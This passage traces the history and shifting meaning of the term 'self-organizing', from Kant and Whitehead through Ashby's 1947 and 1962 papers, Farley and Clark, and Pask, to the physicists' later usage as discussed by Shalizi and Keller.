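Shalizi sets out the argument in *W. Ross Ashby, 1903--1972*. Organisation is the rule that determines a system's future states from its present state, and a self-organizing system would have to change that rule. Making the rule depend on the present state only produces a more complicated rule that still doesn't change. Making it depend on an outside input does change the rule, but then the system has not changed it by itself. If the source of the input is counted as part of the system, the enlarged system has a fixed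 rule again. Ashby concluded that a machine S can only appear to be self-organizing, and only if it is coupled to a second machine. S can then be self-organizing "within the whole" that the two make up.

This is the same arrangement as the hidden switch, with x in place of S and h in place of the second machine. In 1947, too, the complete set of variables had fixed rules, and only a part of it changed its organisation, because of a variable outside that part. Ashby had already written in 1947 that the change of organisation would "appear" to occur. He had made the qualification as early as August 1941, when he distinguished changes of organisation that come from outside a machine, which "are my doing", from changes that come from inside it, each of which is "a break if we ignore the cause". Shalizi finds the same notion of organisation in both papers, and in summarising the earlier one he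 writes that organisation can "apparently" change.

The mathematics is the same, but Ashby changed his mind about what counts as self-organizing. In 1947 he applied the term to the whole machine because the cause of the change lay inside it. By 1962 he required the thing that changes and the thing that causes the change to be identical, and nothing meets that condition. His journal suggests that he had become suspicious of "self-" words in general. In 1960 he wrote that in many ways a system cannot strictly be "self-.....ing", and he indexed self-organisation, self-awareness and self-reproduction as impossible. An index entry from 1948 reads "concept abandoned" under "Organisation", though he can't have abandoned the concept for good, since the 1962 argument depends on it.

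Jeffrey Goldstein, who introduced a 2004 reprint of the 1962 paper, thinks Ashby rejected the idea of a machine changing its own organisation as "superfluous metaphysics". In his reading, anything new in the machine's behaviour comes from a higher level that randomly resets the lower level. This describes the lower level reasonably well but the whole machine less well, because the higher level is also part of the machine. The 1947 proof also doesn't require randomness, since x determines exactly when h will jump.

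The disagreement between the two papers is therefore about where to draw the machine's boundary, which the equations don't determine. Suppose the step-functions are changes in nerve cells. Somebody who describes a brain only by its electrical activity will find that its organisation changes, and since the cause is inside the same skull, it is natural to say that the brain reorganised itself. If another observer also lists the state of every cell, they will find one law throughout. If a drug causes the change, both can agree that the brain did not do it alone. The 1947 usage seems more convenient for a psychiatrist, who will never have the full list of cell states, while the 1962 usage is safer for anyone tempted to think that "self-organizing" names a special power that ordinary machines lack.

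Ashby was no more pessimistic about machines in 1962 than he had been before. In a passage from his paper of that year at Principia Cybernetica Web, he rejected the "dictum that a machine cannot select", which is close to what he had taken James to believe. He argued that every machine selects, because in going to equilibrium it leaves most of its possible states and keeps to a few. This needs no change in the machine's rules. The hidden switch also fits this 1962 description. Taken together, x and h start with h at +1 and move, under one fixed law, towards the state in which x is zero and h is -1.

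### Is the new organisation any better?

Under the 1947 definition, a machine is self-organizing if it is determinate and its organisation changes without outside help, even if the change is for the worse. In the example the jump is useful because it stops x from growing. But if h is instead -1 until x falls to 2 and +1 ever after, and x starts at 3, then x falls toward zero for the first 0.4 units of time. When h jumps, x starts to grow, and ten units later it has passed 44,000. This machine meets the definition as fully as the first one does, and so does a household circuit that heats its own fuse until the fuse melts.

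Ashby knew that most breaks do harm, and an index entry of 1943 reads "Break mostly harmful". To explain improvement, he needed a repeated search for a stable field and critical states in suitable places. The four-page proof supplies neither. It only removes an objection to the search, by showing that a machine can change its rules of behaviour and remain a machine. In 1962 he used "self-organizing" for a change from bad behaviour to good, a requirement missing from his earlier definition.

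The word "organisation" was just as neutral. If it means only the form of a system's rules, then anything that behaves regularly has an organisation, and Ashby was willing to accept this. According to ashby.info, in 1960 he planned to eventually show that a manure heap is as highly organised as a human being.

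## Did Ashby's 1947 paper introduce the term "self-organizing"?

The word "self-organizing" predates Ashby. Immanuel Kant used its German equivalent in 1790, and an English translation of Kant had used "self-organising" by 1892. Ashby may well have been the first to write of "self-organizing systems", but if so, he probably did it in his *Psychometrika* paper, a few months before the usually credited "Principles" paper. The "Principles" paper has a stronger claim to be the first to define the word exactly for machines.

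People who write about the term's history often don't distinguish between the word, the phrase and the technical meaning, which is partly why they credit different people. Carlos Gershenson, who studies complex systems, and his co-authors credit Ashby's 1947 paper in their surveys. Marshall Yovits, of the US Office of Naval Research, credited a 1954 paper by two computer scientists, Belmont Farley and Wesley Clark, in a 1962 preface. The historian of science Evelyn Fox Keller (2008), in *Organisms, Machines, and Thunderstorms*, credits Kant. Keller and Gershenson can both be right if she means the word and he means the phrase. Yovits is wrong on both counts, because Ashby used the phrase in a title seven years before Farley and Clark's paper.

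### Who used the word before Ashby?

Ashby did not coin the word "self-organizing". Kant may not have been the first to use it either, but in the *Critique of Judgment* he called an organism an "organisirtes und sich selbst organisirendes Wesen", which J. H. Bernard's 1892 translation renders as "organised and self-organising being". Kant was explaining how an organism differs from a watch. The wheels of a watch move one another but don't make one another, and a broken watch does not repair itself, whereas each part of an organism helps to produce the others.

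The English philosopher A. N. Whitehead used the noun in *Symbolism* (1927), where he wrote that the "self-organisation of society" depends on widely shared symbols, which call up the same ideas in everyone and point to actions everyone understands. Shalizi (1997) originally wrote in *Self-Organization* that Ashby seemed to have introduced the term. He came across Whitehead's sentence in December 2007 and added it to his page as an earlier but apparently incidental use. In *W. Ross Ashby, 1903--1972* he now describes the "Principles" paper as the first sustained use in print, after "a few older, passing mentions".

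The revised verdict fits the evidence better than the original one. "Sustained" is a matter of degree, and four pages is not much, but Ashby's four pages are about the word's subject from beginning to end, whereas Whitehead used it once and moved on. (Kant's discussion is a harder case, since self-organization is central to it, though he was writing about organisms and in German.)

None of the earlier uses shows that Ashby borrowed the word. English speakers can put "self-" in front of almost any participle, so several people could easily have come up with "self-organizing" independently. Shalizi gives "the self-organization of a miner's union" as a legitimate use, and someone could write that without having read any cybernetics. Likewise, a later author who used the word didn't necessarily get it from Ashby.

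The idea of self-organization is much older than the term. Shalizi traces to Descartes the view that the ordinary laws of nature tend to produce order, which the *Discourse on Method* presented as something God could have arranged. The ancient atomists had instead explained order by chance, given enough time, space and matter. Lucretius added that stable forms produced by chance outlast unstable ones, but according to Shalizi he took the thought no further. His point is close to Ashby's account of how stable fields survive in a machine.

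### What does Ashby's own usage suggest?

In the "Principles" paper, Ashby put "self-organizing" in quotation marks and wrote that people had "widely denied" that a machine could have this property. Neither detail settles whether he was repeating other people's word. Writers put quotation marks around other people's words, but they also use them to introduce a word of their own or an old word in a new sense. And people can deny that something is possible without having Ashby's name for it. His own summary of William James's denial, for instance, doesn't use the word.

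Ashby usually kept track of his vocabulary. In October 1943 he noted that "step-function" was an official word in general use. In January 1945 he collected suggestions for a word to mean "survival-value", in May he decided that "saltus" was better than "break", and in July he listed new names and slogans. None of his 1940s journal summaries contains "self-organizing", and the index of his journal pages on organisation, at ashby.info, has no entry for self-organisation until 1960. In February 1944 he described self-organisation as "spontaneous change of organisation".

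An index and a set of summaries can miss a word that occurs in the full text. Still, if Ashby had thought of "self-organizing" as an important coinage, it would probably appear among the other words he considered. He seems more likely to have chosen it for his readers, perhaps because it made a good title. If he also used it in his November 1941 manuscript, then his own use began earlier, but the order in which the word appeared in print would be the same.

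### Which of the two 1947 papers came first?

Ashby's "Dynamics of the Cerebral Cortex: Automatic Development of Equilibrium in Self-Organizing Systems" appeared in the second issue of *Psychometrika* for 1947. The journal was a quarterly, so that issue was probably due around June. The "Principles" paper is dated October 1947. Unless the *Psychometrika* issue was several months late, the phrase "self-organizing systems" was in print before the "Principles" paper.

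The notes to the *Psychometrika* paper fit this order. Ashby wrote there that the "reorganization" hypothesis requires step-functions, which is the subject of the "Principles" paper, but he referred readers to a proof earlier in the same article. The only work of his own he cited in the notes was his 1940 paper. If the fuller treatment in "Principles" had already been in print, he would have had good reason to mention it. This is weak evidence, since authors don't always cite themselves.

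Ashby may have written the *Psychometrika* paper well before 1947. Its notes use the term "commutive system" for a machine with an unlimited supply of fields. He defined "commutive" systems in his journal around the end of January 1944 and was still using the word in March 1945, but by August 1945 he was writing about "ultrastability". This suggests he drafted the paper in 1944 or the first half of 1945. But the paper gives his address as Barnwood House in Gloucester, where he moved in 1947, so he must have revised at least that detail later and could have changed the title then too.

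The proofs in the "Principles" paper also go back to 1944, so we can't tell from the ideas which paper he wrote first. The order hardly matters for credit, because Ashby wrote both. *Psychometrika* is probably the right citation for the first appearance of "self-organizing systems" in print, and the "Principles" paper is the right one for the first definition for machines.

### What did Farley and Clark add?

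In 1954, Farley and Clark published "Simulation of Self-Organizing Systems by Digital Computer" in a journal for radio engineers interested in information theory. They described a simulated system that began with a largely random organisation and then organised itself to perform a simple task they had set. Shalizi responds to people who credit them with the term by saying that their paper refers to Ashby.

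The dates alone rule out Farley and Clark as the originators. Their reference to Ashby shows that they knew of his work, which makes it more likely that they took the phrase from him. But they could have cited him for his ideas about adaptation and chosen the phrase themselves, or picked it up from someone else.

Farley and Clark also changed the meaning of "self-organizing". A machine that was self-organizing in Ashby's 1947 sense could get worse. Farley and Clark's system had a task, and its reorganisation counted as a success only if it performed the task better. This is much closer to what an engineer would want, and may help explain why Yovits saw their paper as the beginning.

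### How did engineers and physicists change its meaning?

In her 2008 article, Keller describes a "dramatic reframing" of Kant's concept by mid-twentieth-century engineers. Kant had used self-organization to separate organisms from machines, but Ashby and the engineers used the word for something a machine could do. Yovits, who directed the Information Systems Branch at the Office of Naval Research, and the cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster then tried to make self-organization a central topic of American research.

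The term was already being applied to more kinds of things. In *The Natural History of Networks* (1960), the English cyberneticist Gordon Pask gave a marsh, a colony of micro-organisms, a research team and a man as examples of networks with a self-organizing character. He thought an observer had to approach such networks as a natural historian would, by interacting with them, much as one gets to know a rabbit run by almost living the part of a rabbit. Ashby's 1947 definition is hard to apply to Pask's marsh because it requires a complete set of variables and a way of starting the system twice from the same state, and nobody has either for a marsh.

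Ashby's own usage changed as well. In a handout of 1961 quoted by Principia Cybernetica Web, he defined a system as self-organizing if its behaviour becomes more redundant as the record of it gets longer. In information theory, redundancy is

R = 1 - H/Hmax

where H measures how uncertain the system's states are, in bits, and Hmax is the most that H could be. Take a machine with four states. If it moves among them at random and visits all four equally often, H and Hmax are both 2 bits and R is zero. If it later keeps to two of them, still at random, H falls to 1 bit and R rises to one half. Somebody could also get R up to one half by redescribing the original machine as having sixteen possible states, which raises Hmax to 4 bits while H stays at 2. Ashby excluded that case, since only the description has changed.

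By this test, an incubator that settles at its proper temperature is self-organizing, but it would fail the 1947 test because its rules never change. The handout is also hard to reconcile with his paper in the 1962 symposium volume, in which he denied that any machine could be self-organizing in the strict sense. Presumably he offered the measure as a substitute for a stricter notion he had come to think impossible.

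According to Keller (2009), in the second part of *Organisms, Machines, and Thunderstorms*, the cybernetic work ended with the rise of the kind of artificial intelligence that Marvin Minsky promoted at MIT and the demise of Frank Rosenblatt's Perceptron, an early learning machine. She finds a gap of almost twenty years, from the mid-1960s to the early 1980s, in lists of conferences on self-organization. Meanwhile, physicists had begun to use the word for something else. The first such use she knows of is in a 1967 paper by Ilya Prigogine and Grégoire Nicolis, who mentioned "self-organizing" open systems almost as an aside and, like Ashby twenty years earlier, put the term in quotation marks.

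Prigogine and Nicolis were interested in structures that form when energy flows through a system and keeps it far from equilibrium. A familiar example is a thin layer of fluid heated from below. At a critical rate of heating, the uniform layer becomes unstable and the fluid settles into a regular pattern of hexagons. No one arranges the hexagons, so it is natural to say the fluid organises itself.

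The fluid does not meet Ashby's 1947 definition, however. Under constant heating, the rules that govern the fluid stay the same, so its organisation in his sense doesn't change. If an experimenter turns up the heat, the rules change, but the cause is outside the fluid. The definition could apply only if a switch inside the apparatus turned up the heat in response to the fluid's state, and even then "self-organizing" would refer to the change in the rules rather than to the hexagons.

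Keller points out that the physicists' sense once again separates organisms from machines, because a machine needs an outside designer. Unlike Kant's sense, it groups organisms with patterns in lifeless matter, such as thunderstorms. Ashby had set out to show that a machine could reorganise itself, so on this point the modern usage is nearly the reverse of his.

Scholars disagree about how closely the two traditions are related. Wolfgang Krohn and his colleagues, in a 1990 book, treated the work from von Foerster to Prigogine as one paradigm. Keller thinks that the approaches are fundamentally different and that the physicists' version owed more to mathematics developed in the Soviet Union, very little of which used the term. Her view seems more plausible as an account of the word's later popularity. Shalizi searched Dissertation Abstracts, an index of doctoral theses, and found no words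 beginning with "self-organ" before 1954 and only four theses with such words before 1970. The number rose to 17 from 1971 to 1980, 126 in the following decade and 593 from 1991 to 2000. Most of the growth came after physicists took up the word, though we can't tell from these counts where each author learned it.

Shalizi defines "self-organizing" differently from Ashby. He counts a process as self-organizing if, with only constant or random input from outside, it becomes more complex over time, meaning that predicting it takes more information. Predicting a machine that has come to rest takes no information, so its complexity in Shalizi's sense is zero, but it has the highest possible redundancy, which is what Ashby looked for in 1961.

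### Which later ideas are not in the "Principles" paper?

Ashby's definition of "self-organizing" in the "Principles" paper does not mention global patterns or local interactions. A machine with one ordinary variable and one hidden switch satisfies it, and such a machine is too small to have a global pattern. Some surveys mistakenly credit Ashby with coining the term in a newer sense, for global patterns that arise from local interactions among many elements, such as hexagons in a heated fluid or a flock of birds.

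Other accounts mistakenly credit the 1947 paper with Ashby's principle that "every determinate system goes to equilibrium". Principia Cybernetica Web quotes those words from page 115 of a reader edited by Walter Buckley. Pages 108 to 118 of that reader contain Ashby's "Principles of the self-organizing system", which first appeared in 1962. The 1947 paper's title differs only by the added word "Dynamic", so the two are easy to confuse. The 1947 proof couldn't support the principle, since it also covers machines that run away instead of reaching equilibrium.

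Ashby's theorem in *Psychometrika* comes closer to the principle than anything else he published in 1947. In the paper's abstract, he called the development of equilibrium "unavoidable and largely irreversible", but the theorem covers only systems that keep acquiring new fields.
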